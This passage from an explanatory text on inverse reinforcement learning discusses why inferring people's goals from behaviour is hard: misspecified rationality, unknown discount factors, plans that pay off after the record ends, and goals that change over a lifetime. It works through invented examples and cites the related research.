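| Boltzmann-rational agent | Any error, if the real agent takes the best action most often in every state and takes every other action sometimes | A wrong value of β |

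An observer using the Boltzmann model can therefore identify the better action even when the agent often makes mistakes. If Marta is distracted and takes the better turn only 60% of the time, an observer who expected 88% will underestimate how much she prefers it, but will still identify it as better. The observer will get the order wrong if a bias makes a worse action the most likely one. If the agent in the corridor usually opens the first door when it wants the red gem, the observer will conclude that opening the door is the better action for it.

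Neither model is robust to errors about what the agent's actions do or about its discount function. For example, Marta may believe that the post office is shut all week, while the observer assumes she knows it is open. However much data the observer has, the policies that are best under the inferred rewards may then not be best under her actual rewards.

Under these theorems, any difference in the best policies or the ranking counts as a failure, even a trivial one. Skalse and Abate expected that a small error about what actions do, or about discounting, would usually have a small effect. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the errors and found that a very mild mismatch between the model and the agent can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards. This result doesn't show how often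 such errors occur with real people.

An observer can also be wrong about which actions were available. Steinhardt and Evans warn that an observer who wrongly thinks an agent had an option may conclude that the agent strongly values not taking it. For example, an observer who wrongly thinks Marta could have posted the parcel from home may infer from her walk to the post office that she loves walking. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work showing that errors of this kind can be catastrophic.

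### When mistakes reveal more than good planning

An observer who understands an agent's mistakes can sometimes learn more about what it wants from those mistakes than from perfect planning. Chan and colleagues showed this by simulating people with eight kinds of irrationality, including excessive optimism, short-sightedness and random errors. The observer knew the kind and strength of the irrationality, and had to identify a person's rewards from 64 possibilities. After 30 actions, seven of the eight kinds allowed better inferences than perfect rationality at some strengths. The exception was a distorted response to gains and losses. Many strengths made the inferences worse, especially the most extreme ones.

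In their driving example, a simulated driver has to merge into traffic, and the observer wants to know how much she cares about speed. A driver who looks seven steps ahead merges between two cars whatever her preference, so her behaviour reveals almost nothing about it. A driver who looks only three steps ahead also merges if she cares little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake if she cares a lot.

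The observer considered four possible reward functions. With the far-sighted driver, it typically gave the true one a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. With the short-sighted driver, the probability was typically about 50%.

The observer benefits only if they know which rewards lead to which mistakes. In another of Chan and colleagues' examples, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because she has not noticed a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, since otherwise the person would have gone further.

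In the simulations, an observer that wrongly assumed the Boltzmann rule could end up with a worse estimate than its prior. Similarly, assuming full foresight made the red gem seem less likely after the agent wasted its key.

An approximate model may be enough to avoid this. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew the kind of irrationality but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed the Boltzmann rule. This result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's but weaker, because it describes average performance in small simulations with a short list of possible rewards, whereas Skalse and Abate asked when an observer is guaranteed to get the right answer.

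### Why prediction does not settle what someone values

Predicting an agent's behaviour does not always require choosing between explanations for it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers all the models of the world that an AI system might have, given its past behaviour. It then works out the range of actions the system could take in new circumstances, without identifying which model is the true one.

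Even perfect predictions of a person's behavior would not show what that person values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. Bob may value smoking, or he may be addicted and refuse treatment because he is in denial about the health effects or thinks he would inevitably start again.

Even if an observer could see what Bob would do in unlimited hypothetical situations, such as after a price rise or a move to another city, the theory that he values smoking would still predict his behaviour accurately across a wide range of them. Standard IRL would therefore infer that smoking is rewarding for him, and more data of the same kind would not correct it. An assistant relying on that inference might offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans think the assistant should not do this, and argue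 that holding back would not impose anyone else's values on Bob.

Steinhardt and Evans discuss giving more weight to choices that people make after reflection. Someone who has thought for a long time, consulted experts or tried out the options may be more likely to choose what they really value. If Bob decided to quit smoking after a smoke-free month and a long talk with his doctor, that decision would count for more than his later choice to light a cigarette. Steinhardt and Evans think it is hard to turn this idea into a practical and safe algorithm. It also depends on a normative assumption, because we can't tell from a record of Bob's choices that the reflective ones are closer to his values.

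Reflection may also change what a person wants. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes it hardly affects his health. An assistant could help him get what he wants now, or what he would want if he knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which it should do.

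## Inferring goals whose payoff comes late or after the record ends

In a long plan, the effort and expense often come first and the reward comes at the end, when the observer may no longer be watching. Most of the recorded actions then fit several goals. The observer also has to work out how much the agent values distant rewards, since a patient person with a modest goal can act just like an impatient person with an ambitious one.

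### Ninety-nine dull days

Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to accomplish an important goal on day 100. A program that models this person as enjoying boring tasks will predict 99% of their actions correctly. A program that models the goal correctly could predict every action, but two mistakes about the details would make it less accurate than the first program.

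The same thing can happen when programs assign probabilities. Suppose Marta studies bookkeeping for 99 evenings and takes an exam on day 100. (The probabilities in this example are invented.) One model assumes that she enjoys studying, so it gives each evening of study a probability of 0.99 and the exam a probability of 0.01. Its *log-likelihood*, the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole record, is

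99 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 = −5.60

A second model correctly assumes that Marta wants the qualification, but it describes her routine only vaguely and predicts more evenings off. If it assigns probability p to what she does on each of the 100 days, its log-likelihood is 100 × ln p, which is lower than the wrong model's −5.60 when p is below about 0.946. With p = 0.93, the record favours the wrong model by about 5 to 1, even though the observer saw Marta take the exam.

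The longer the plan, the more accurate the second model has to be, because the exam is still only one observation.

| Length of the plan | Daily probability at which the two models tie |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.63 |
| 100 days | 0.946 |
| 1,000 days | 0.985 |

A record that stops early is even worse. With p = 0.97, the evidence favors the second model by 13 to 1 if the observer sees the exam, but favors the first by 7.5 to 1 if the record ends the night before.

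Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour contains more detail than this. Marta might skip the chapters that the exam doesn't cover and practise on past papers, which she would be less likely to do if she were studying for fun. Even if the record stopped before the exam, the model with p = 0.93 would catch up if each day's details were only about 6.5% more probable under the right goal.

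Steinhardt and Evans reply that a model of the underlying mechanism does not always predict better than one that ignores it. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, but when they wrote, the models that best predicted the next word treated text as a chain of words. The tree structure seemed to matter only in uncommon cases, and they suspect that the same could be true of plans. The example shows that the observer can't count on the details to help, because they favour the right goal only if the observer has a good model of how people revise for exams. As an analogy from one field, it doesn't show how often the problem would arise with human goals.

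Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. For example, if a program models someone as enjoying boring tasks, it will predict that they carry on even when a short cut to the goal appears. A cancelled exam would be a similar test. After 49 evenings, the odds are about 21 to 1 in favour of the enjoyment model over the qualification model with p = 0.93. Marta then hears that the exam is off and stops studying. If this has a probability of 0.01 under the enjoyment model and 0.9 under the qualification model, the odds become about 4 to 1 in favour of the qualification, although the observer never sees an exam. However, the observer has to know which predictions matter, which requires having the right goal on the list.

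### Long records and snapshots

To see a plan unfold, an observer needs *panel data*, which follow the same people over time. Steinhardt and Evans point out that short snapshots of many different people are much easier to get. They compare these to *repeated cross-sections*, such as opinion polls that question different voters each time. If a candidate's support rises by two percentage points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% switched away.

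An observer who sees only snapshots of a group may be unable to tell whether its members have different goals or are at different stages of the same plan. Suppose an observer visits a library on many evenings and always finds 75 people studying and 25 writing job applications, but doesn't record who they are. Everyone there might be studying only to get a job, spending nine months on study and then three on applications, having started at different times. Alternatively, 75 people might study for pleasure year after year while the other 25 are always looking for work. The snapshots would be the same either way, but following a few people for a year would show the difference.

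Information such as people's ages could help to separate the groups, although Steinhardt and Evans doubt that it would be enough in general.

Some internet companies have long records of individuals, but these mostly cover what people do online. Steinhardt and Evans describe a student who reads course notes and Wikipedia on most days. The company's records will probably include the reading, but they are less likely to show that the student took the final exam, passed the class and got an internship as a result. The records can therefore include the student's effort without the benefits that motivated it. Several more years of records would add more reading and could make an observer more confident that reading was the goal.

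*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel and daily activities, warns of a similar error. If the data leave out something that affects people's choices, the inferred reward can include its effect as though it were a preference. For example, someone who seems to like staying at home may be looking after a child or have no accessible transport.

Even a complete record is harder to interpret if the agent's rewards change along the way. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that ambiguity can then arise at every step, not just once for the whole record. One of its methods looks for the explanation with the fewest reward changes. This would suit someone who changes direction once or twice but not one who gradually revises a project over a lifetime.

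### Patience or a larger reward

An observer who sees someone work towards a distant payoff can explain it by a large reward or by a discount function that gives distant rewards a lot of weight. Suppose Marta repeatedly chooses between 10 points now and a larger reward, R, in five years. She follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and chooses to wait 88% of the time, so the delayed reward must be worth 2 points more to her than the immediate one. If she multiplies a reward's value by γ for each year of delay, then

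γ⁵ × R = 12

Many combinations of γ and R satisfy this equation.

| Discount factor γ | Weight on a reward in five years | Size of the reward, R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 384 |

Watching her make the same choice a thousand more times would not narrow this down. Economists have known about the problem since at least 1994. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) credits Rust with showing that year that choices do not determine the discount factor without further restrictions, and Magnac and Thesmar with extending the result in 2002. Researchers often deal with this by assuming they already know the discount factor, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes.

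Changing the delay would help. If Marta had to wait six years for the same reward, she would still choose it 69% of the time with γ = 0.9, but only 17% of the time with γ = 0.7. More generally, economists look for something that changes an agent's future payoffs but not its present ones. They call the assumption that it leaves present payoffs unchanged an *exclusion restriction*.

Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved that an exclusion restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set, which may contain more than one value. As a simplified example, suppose an offer gives Marta 10 points in one year and takes 10 points away in two, and her choices show that it is worth 1.6 points to her. If γ is her yearly discount factor, then 10γ − 10γ² = 1.6, so γ could be 0.8, which would make her fairly patient, or 0.2, which would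 mean she cares little about next year and even less about the year after.

Suitable data exist for some decisions. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes research that estimated firms' discount factors from a programme that mainly subsidized future production instead of upfront investment. But it notes that such studies also assume a form for the payoff function, so it is unclear how much of the estimate comes from the data. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* openly relies on such assumptions, restricting the shape of the payoffs to identify the discount factor.

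### A slightly wrong discount rate

An observer who assumes a discount factor will probably get it slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely. The effect of a small error grows with the delay. If Marta's yearly discount factor is 0.95 and the observer assumes 0.96, the observer will underestimate a reward one year away by about 1% and a reward 40 years away by about 34%.

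Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because the rewards it adds and takes away cancel out. The amounts needed for them to cancel depend on the discount factor, which can cause another, less obvious problem even when delays are short.

Suppose Marta can take an ordinary job now, worth 2 points, or a year-long course that leads to a better job. She takes the course. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.96 considers two reward functions that differ only by shaping.

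| Reward function | Course | Job after the course | Total value if γ = 0.96 | Total value if γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | −3 | 12 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| Extreme | −963 | 1,012 | 8.5 | −1.6 |

With γ = 0.96, the two reward functions give the course the same total value, so an observer cannot tell from Marta's choice which one is true. If the moderate one is true but the observer settles on the extreme one, a helper who plans using the extreme one and Marta's real discount factor of 0.95 will tell her to skip the course.

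In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

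The theorem applies to optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents, and to any other model in which shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. It requires only that the agent's actions have some effect on what happens next. However, it is a worst-case result over all possible reward functions, so one contrived example is enough to rule out a guarantee.

Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem. If the observer in the example knew that every reward was between −50 and 50 points, shaping could lower the value of the course by only about 0.4 points when γ = 0.95, and the helper would still recommend it. But it is hard to find a restriction that excludes the extreme reward functions without excluding the true one.

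### When the agent's discounting is not exponential

Knowing an agent's discount function exactly may not be enough to infer its goals if that function isn't exponential. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that even with this knowledge and unlimited data, the agent's behaviour can leave its rewards too ambiguous to determine the best policy under exponential discounting.

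For example, suppose Marta discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so a reward one year away has half its immediate value. The ordinary job is still worth 2 points, and the course leads directly to the other job.

| | Course | Job after the course | Value to Marta now | Value with exponential discounting, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes the course and wants the job | −3 | 12 | 3 | 8.4 |
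| She enjoys the course and dislikes the job | 7 | −8 | 3 | −0.6 |

Marta takes the course in both cases, and under the Boltzmann rule she would do so equally often. But an adviser who used exponential discounting to give her future more weight would recommend the course only in the first case. The observer again cannot tell whether she is working for a later reward or enjoying the work.

Skalse and Abate give two versions of the result, both for environments where every episode must end within a limited number of steps. The first applies if the agent's discount function differs from the adviser's at any delay that could matter, but it guarantees the problem only in some environments. The second covers nearly all such environments, but requires the two functions to give different relative weights to a reward one step away. Both versions hold whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or resolute.

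The result also covers agents that ignore any reward more than a fixed number of steps away. An observer cannot infer the size of a reward from such an agent's choices until the reward comes within that range.

The ambiguity matters most when an observer wants to know what the agent would choose if it weighted the future differently. An observer might naturally ask this about a person who keeps putting off something important.

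### Why a shorter horizon can fit better

The true discount factor is hard to find, and choosing the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour can give a value that is too low, as Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) show in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments, IRL programs often imitated an expert better when they assumed that the expert looked less far ahead than it really did.

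Their explanation is *overfitting*, in which a program fits accidental features of a small data set and then predicts new cases poorly. When distant rewards matter more, a program can explain the data with a wider range of policies, which makes overfitting easier. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the expert's. It is the sum of two terms:

- The first comes from errors in the inferred reward. It shrinks as the data increase and grows as the assumed discount factor rises.
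- The second comes from planning with the wrong discount factor. It shrinks to zero as the assumed value approaches the true one.

With little data, lowering the discount factor can therefore reduce the first term by more than it increases the second. The limit is too loose to show how large the benefit is. For example, if the true discount factor is 0.99 and the program assumes 0.9, the second term alone is 90 times the largest possible reward for one step, and no policy could lose more than 100 times that reward.

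The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues tested two IRL methods on four kinds of grid puzzle, with ten environments of each kind and a true discount factor of 0.99. They counted the states in which the learned policy's action differed from the expert's. The best discount factor was below 0.99 for both methods in all four puzzles, whatever the amount of data.

The best discount factor was high with very little data, fell with a moderate amount, and rose again as data became plentiful, so a shorter horizon was not always better when there was less data. With very little data, a high discount factor helped the program guess what the expert would do in states it had not seen.

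Xu and colleagues recommend choosing the discount factor by *cross-validation*. For each of 20 discount factors, their program learned from 80% of the expert's actions, then it kept the factor that best predicted the other 20%. This worked almost as well as choosing the factor with access to the expert's actions in every state.

Xu and colleagues measured how well a program copies an expert's actions, but did not test whether it found the true rewards. When a goal pays off late, a program can copy the actions well and still get the rewards wrong. A model in which Marta looks only ten days ahead cannot explain most of her studying by an exam on day 100, so it has to treat studying as rewarding in itself. Cross-validation may not reveal the mistake. If the program sets aside 20 of her 100 days at random, there is only a 20% chance that they include the exam, and even then the exam day is just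 one of 20 predictions. A short horizon that fits well is therefore weak evidence that a person is short-sighted.

### Comparing people with different horizons

The behaviour of several people who want the same thing but differ in patience can provide evidence that one person's behaviour does not. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) infers one reward function for a group of experts and a separate discount factor for each. It gives the example of intensive care doctors who take patients off ventilators at different times. A doctor who does this sooner may share the others' aims but give more weight to immediate changes in the patient.

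Each extra expert adds one unknown discount factor, but also shows how someone with the same rewards behaves in every state. If the states lie at different distances from the rewards, few combinations of discount factors may fit all the experts' behavior. If all the experts faced only Marta's choice between 10 points now and R points in five years, comparing them would not determine R, because each new expert would add one equation and one unknown.

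Yao and colleagues tested their approach in three small simulated environments, with three experts in each. They tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination was compatible with all three experts' behaviour. When they used only two experts in one environment, every pair of discount factors was compatible with the experts' behaviour under some reward function. About 40% of those reward functions worked badly in new tasks.

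They developed two methods for finding the experts' rewards and discount factors. The faster one recovered the order of the discount factors but not their exact values, so it could identify the most patient expert but not how patient that expert was. In theory, the slower method can identify both the rewards and the discount factors if there are enough experts. In practice, it only has to match the experts' behaviour approximately, so more combinations of rewards and discount factors fit than the theory suggests.

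The approach requires the experts to have exactly the same reward function but different discount factors. The tests also gave the program the rules of the environment and each expert's complete policy. A hospital may have records of many doctors making similar decisions, but an observer would have to assume that the doctors share aims. That assumption is much less plausible for people writing novels or raising children.

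### Which remedies can use existing data

An observer can apply some of these remedies to an ordinary record, while others need data that few people have.

| Remedy | What it needs | Is this usually available? |
|---|---|---|
| Look for events that change only the payoff | A cancelled exam, a short cut or a similar event, and the agent's response | Sometimes, if the record is long |
| Follow the same person throughout the plan | A continuous record of what they do online and offline | Rarely |
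| Estimate the discount factor from changes in future payoffs | Similar choices with different delays or later rewards | For some economic decisions, but seldom for a project that someone undertakes once |
| Restrict the possible rewards | A reason to think that the true reward meets the restriction | It needs no new behavioural data, but the record cannot confirm the restriction |
| Choose a horizon by cross-validation | The existing record | Yes, but it tests predictions of actions, not the inferred goal |
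| Compare people with different horizons | Several people with the same rewards and nearly complete records of their choices | In simulations, and perhaps in some professions |

If the agent is still available, an observer can collect some of the missing evidence by offering choices between payoffs with different delays. For example, the observer could ask Marta to choose between a three-month course and a two-year course that leads to a better job. Her choice would help show how she weighs payoffs over the next two years, but the observer would need a further assumption to apply it to a payoff 40 years away.

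## Where the methods break down for lifelong projects

Discounting is one obstacle to inferring a goal that someone pursues for forty years. As an invented case shows, the methods also rely on assumptions that fail over such a long period, though they do little harm over an afternoon.

At 30, a scholar named Ilse starts a dictionary of a regional language that few children still learn. She plans a single volume for schools and expects to finish in ten years. At 42, after finding that many words have changed meaning, she decides to trace every word's history with dated quotations. She asks newspaper readers to send in examples and trains two assistants. When she dies at 70, she has reached the letter M. The assistants finish the dictionary 16 years later.

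### A goal that changes along the way

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model gives an agent only one goal, so an observer using it has to find a goal that explains all forty years. If the historical dictionary fits the last 28 years best, the observer will probably choose it and treat the first 12 years as bad planning, since someone who wanted dated quotations would have noted the dates from the start.

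Newer methods let the goal change over time. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, infer a small set of reward functions, each representing a goal, and the probability that the agent is following each one at each step. A neural network reads the record so far and gives each reward function a weight, which serves as its prior in Bayes' rule. Suppose the network gives the school volume 0.7 and the historical dictionary 0.3. Ilse then spends a morning in an archive, which has a probability of 0.1 if she is working on the school volume and 0.6 if she is working on the dictionary. The probability that she is working on the dictionary rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 72%.

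In one test, a simulated agent headed for a corner of a grid, and each barrier it met made it more likely to give up and head for the opposite corner. Given 1,024 runs as data, the program predicted new runs better than four other methods. It also most accurately recovered the reward for giving up, although a method that assumed a single reward did slightly better on the original goal.

Researchers have to choose the number of reward functions, and predictive accuracy is a poor guide. Sheng and colleagues found that predictions for recordings of mice in a maze and of robot arms kept improving as they allowed more goals, up to the maximum of six. In the robot recordings, though, the extra goals produced fragments too short to interpret. Better predictions would therefore not show whether Ilse had two goals or six.

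She may also have changed her mind gradually. Sheng and colleagues describe an earlier method that treats the reward as a mixture of goals whose proportions shift smoothly over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* includes a method for agents whose changing rewards all depend on the same set of features. Either could represent a scholar who slowly came to care more about history and less about brevity, if the record of her early work were detailed enough to show the change.

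Behaviour can also change while the long-term goal stays the same. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a cyclist who stops to fix a flat tyre on the way to meet a friend. The repair becomes the immediate goal, but only as a step towards the meeting. Ilse may spend two years raising money without wanting the dictionary any less. People also get better at what they do. Ilse's later entries may be longer because she wanted a different dictionary, or because she had learned to write better entries. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) infers the reward of an agent that is still learning how to obtain it, but assumes a particular learning algorithm.

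### A plan with gaps in it

Ilse could not have worked out the whole dictionary at 30, and trying would have wasted time. Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, explains why people commit to things before they know how to do them. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to settle some questions in advance. Settled intentions also make it easier to coordinate with other people and with one's own later actions.

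Bratman's example is an intention to fly home on Sunday. He doesn't yet know how he will get to the airport, so he has to work that out. His other plans rule out some options, such as an afternoon limousine that would make him miss a meeting with a friend. He has to fill in the details only when he needs them. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied the idea to artificial intelligence by designing an agent whose existing plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do.

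In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, a partial plan specifies every action for a short stretch and nothing beyond it. Bratman's traveller has a different kind of incomplete plan, which reaches all the way home but has gaps in the middle. Ilse's plan is like the traveller's, because she intends to publish a dictionary and knows that somebody will have to edit the letter S, but not who will do it or how.

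Bratman also argues that people normally don't reconsider a settled intention, and that this is often reasonable even when reconsidering would have changed their minds. Reconsidering takes time and can disrupt other plans. Forty years of work may therefore contain few decisions. Suppose that whenever Ilse weighs the dictionary against another career, she is twice as likely to continue if she values it highly as if she does not. If she does this five times and continues each time, her choices multiply the odds that she values it highly by 2⁵, or 32. An observer who treats each of her 10,000 working days as a new decision multiplies those odds by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A better model would count only the occasions when she reconsidered, but an observer can seldom tell when those were.

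The goal can be incomplete too. The philosopher Henry Richardson argues in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) that people can reason about their final goals as well as the means to them. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, describes one way to do this, which is to make a goal more specific in light of other goals that may conflict with it. On this view, Ilse may have wanted a good dictionary of the language all along and decided at 42 what a good one would contain.

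An observer could describe the same actions as a switch between two goals or as one goal that became more specific. The second description is hard to put into a planning program, which needs a test for whether the goal has been met. For example, at 30, Ilse could not have said whether a dictionary without dates would meet her goal.

Research on planning offers a partial model of such revisions. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) describes work in which an agent chooses a new goal partway through a plan. The agent considers how far the new goal is from the old one, how well it fits the actions already taken and how much effort it would take to achieve. For example, a delivery agent might deliver one package instead of two. An observer could use the same considerations to set priors for different revisions. A historical dictionary that reuses Ilse's notes would then be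 a more likely new goal than a novel. However, someone would still have to think of the dictionary before the program could rate it.

### Projects inside and beside the dictionary

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their program treats every goal as final. Ilse's dictionary, however, contains smaller projects, such as finishing the letter B, and serves larger ones, such as keeping the language alive.

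Existing methods can represent the smaller projects. The programs that Zandonati and colleagues infer can include subgoals and the order in which to achieve them. It is harder to represent why she wants the dictionary at all. De Font-Reaulx points out that a utility function can record how much someone values two things, but not that she values one because of the other. He proposes calculating the value of an outcome o as

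V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is what outcome o is worth for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much the person believes o changes the expected value of a further outcome x.

Suppose the dictionary is worth 10 points to Ilse for its own sake, and having schools teach the language is worth 100. She thinks schools will teach it with probability 0.5 if she completes the dictionary and 0.2 if she doesn't. Completing the dictionary is then worth 10 + 100 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 40. If she counts the remaining effort as a loss of 25 points, she should continue.

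A rival then publishes a good school dictionary, and Ilse now thinks the probability is 0.5 whether or not she finishes hers. Her own dictionary is worth only 10, so she should stop. An observer who had inferred a fixed reward of 40 would expect her to continue and might blame temptation or poor planning when she stopped.

Knowing why Ilse wants the dictionary also helps an observer infer values she has never acted on. De Font-Reaulx, for example, would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had occasion to show it. Similarly, someone who knows Ilse cares about the language can infer that she would want a local archive to keep its recordings of old speakers. But the proposal is theoretical, and de Font-Reaulx knew of no Bayesian IRL method that included such a hierarchy. The observer would also need to know what Ilse believes a dictionary would do.

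The dictionary also competes with other things Ilse wants. Bratman (1984) notes in *Two Faces of Intention* that a person can reasonably want to play basketball and finish a paper on the same day, knowing there is time for only one, but cannot reasonably intend to do both. An observer could use this to rule out combinations of projects that she believes cannot all succeed.

One exception is that people can try for something without intending it in this sense. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. He can hit the target in either game, but the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both. Aiming at both is reasonable because it improves his chances of hitting one. If Ilse applies for a grant to continue the dictionary and for a job abroad that would end it, she may mean to take whichever she gets. An observer would be wrong to rule out either goal just because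 the two conflict.

### Actions and effects that the model leaves out

The actions in a puzzle come from a short list, and in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tests each action had a predictable effect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that in real environments there are often infinitely many possible actions, with uncertain effects, and suggest planners that sample from the possibilities. Such planners can handle a very large set of actions, but the modeler still has to describe the set and simulate what the actions do.

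Suppose the observer's model only allows Ilse to draft an entry, revise one or rest. When she spends six months writing to newspapers to recruit readers, the model records no progress. A test for long runs of irrelevant actions could indicate that she has abandoned the dictionary, even though she is organizing the help she needs to complete it.

The observer also needs to know what she expects her actions to achieve. Suppose she loses 1 point for each year of work and gains nothing from the dictionary until it is complete. An observer who assumes she always knew how long it would take will infer that it is worth more than 40 points to her. But she may have believed at 30 that ten years would be enough, and at 40, 50 and 60 that ten more would be. Each decision to go on then shows only that the dictionary was worth more than 10 points to her.

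Methods that infer what people believe their actions will do could correct this in principle. The one Reddy and colleagues tested on a video game first requires observations of the person attempting several tasks with known goals, which nobody can arrange for a dictionary. A letter in which Ilse promises her publisher the final volume within ten years would be more useful, if she was being honest.

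### When it matters how the work was done

Suppose a publisher offers to finish Ilse's dictionary within a year by copying the remaining entries from a rival dictionary. She refuses, even though the result would be word for word the book she had hoped to write. An observer who defines her goal only by what the finished book contains would take her refusal as evidence that she doesn't want the book finished.

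A *reward machine* can represent what Ilse wants. It has a finite set of stages, and rules that set the next stage and the reward after each event. The stage records whatever still matters about the past. Ilse's machine could change stage as soon as anyone copied an entry, and give no reward for a dictionary completed after that. It could also track who wrote the entries, if she cared about that.

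*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers reward machines from behaviour. The program starts with a random machine, makes random changes to it and uses the Boltzmann rule to score how well each version explains the agent's actions. In one simulated task, the agent earned 1 point for bringing weak coffee to an office and 2 for strong coffee, so its reward on arrival depended on where it had been. A new agent trained on the inferred rewards averaged 2.0 points per run. The original agent averaged 1.37 because the researchers had made it act imperfectly.

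*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) identifies the evidence that reveals separate stages. If an agent acts differently in the same situation after two different histories, those histories must have led to different stages. The observer would therefore learn most if Ilse had two identical drafts, one original and one copied, and published only the original. Even then, several reward machines may predict the same behaviour, because she might value original work or might dislike copying.

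Topper and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the number of stages and the possible rewards. Even with four stages, five kinds of event and three possible rewards, there are 20 combinations of stage and event, each with 12 possible rules, which gives 12²⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹, machines.

### A life happens only once

These methods learn from repetition. Topper and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 runs of each task, and the mouse data contained 238 stretches of 500 steps. Shehab and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the agent would act after every possible history up to a certain length, which in practice means averaging over many records. They prove that it is enough for this length to equal the number of situations times the square of the maximum number of stages. With 50 situations and up to four stages, that is 800 steps. Ilse's life easily contains 800 steps,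 but they happen in only one order, because she cannot start again at 30 and receive the publisher's offer before she has become attached to the work.

Some parts of Ilse's life do repeat. The mouse data came from ten animals that each spent seven hours in the maze, and the researchers cut those records into pieces. In the same way, an observer could treat each of her thousands of dictionary entries as a separate episode and learn how long she will search for an early quotation, or how she balances detail against length. This would show her standards but little about why she chose a dictionary over another career, since she rarely faced that choice.

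Records of other lexicographers could show how long dictionaries usually take and how often their editors change the scope. But the observer could use these records as evidence of Ilse's reasons only by assuming that she shared the other editors' reasons.

### Completion after death

As with Marta's parcel, the inference depends on where the modeler ends the trajectory, because others may complete the dictionary after Ilse dies.

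At 65, Ilse can spend her remaining years writing entries or preparing an editing guide for her assistants. Suppose the completed dictionary is worth 10 points and she makes the following estimates:

| How she spends her time | Chance that she completes the dictionary herself | Chance that anyone ever completes it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing entries | 5% | 20% |
| Preparing the guide | 0% | 60% |

If she wants the dictionary to exist, writing entries is worth 2 points and preparing the guide is worth 6. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she will prepare the guide with probability 0.98. If she wants to be the one who completes it, writing entries is worth 0.5 and preparing the guide is worth 0, so she will prepare the guide with probability 0.38. An observer with equal priors who saw her prepare the guide would give the first goal a probability of 0.72.

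If the modeled trajectory ends at her death, only a dictionary she completes herself earns any reward. She then chooses the guide with probability 0.38 under either goal, so her choice tells the observer nothing about which goal she has.

To continue the trajectory, the observer has to model what Ilse expected her assistants to do. Their success 16 years later is evidence about her goal only to the extent that it shows what she could have expected. The assistants may also change the goal. If they drop the dated quotations after the letter Q, they may produce a dictionary that she would have accepted at 30 but rejected at 60.

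Her goal also determines how to classify her plan. If she wanted to complete the dictionary herself, the plan had failed by the time she died. If she wanted the dictionary to exist, she could no longer pursue the plan, but she had not abandoned it and it could still succeed. Whether its success would benefit her is a separate question.

### What more data can settle

Letters, diaries and dated drafts would help with several of these problems. An observer could combine them with Ilse's behaviour, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant combines a person's requests with their actions. Her letters could show when she reconsidered the dictionary, what alternatives she had and when she expected to finish.

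At 30 she had not yet faced the choice between the two dictionaries, so no amount of data would reveal which one she wanted then. An observer with a complete record of her thoughts at that age should include "not yet decided" on the list of goals and attach a date to every inference. Reporting a 50% probability for each dictionary would suggest that she had a definite preference the observer couldn't identify.

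| Assumption that fails | Data that would help | What could remain unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is fixed from the start | Dated drafts and letters about the change | Whether she switched goals or made one goal more specific |
| There is one final goal | Her reasons, and her response when a rival publishes | How she would weigh projects that never came into conflict |
| The observer knows the actions and their effects | Diaries that record her options and expected finishing dates | Which unrecorded options she considered |
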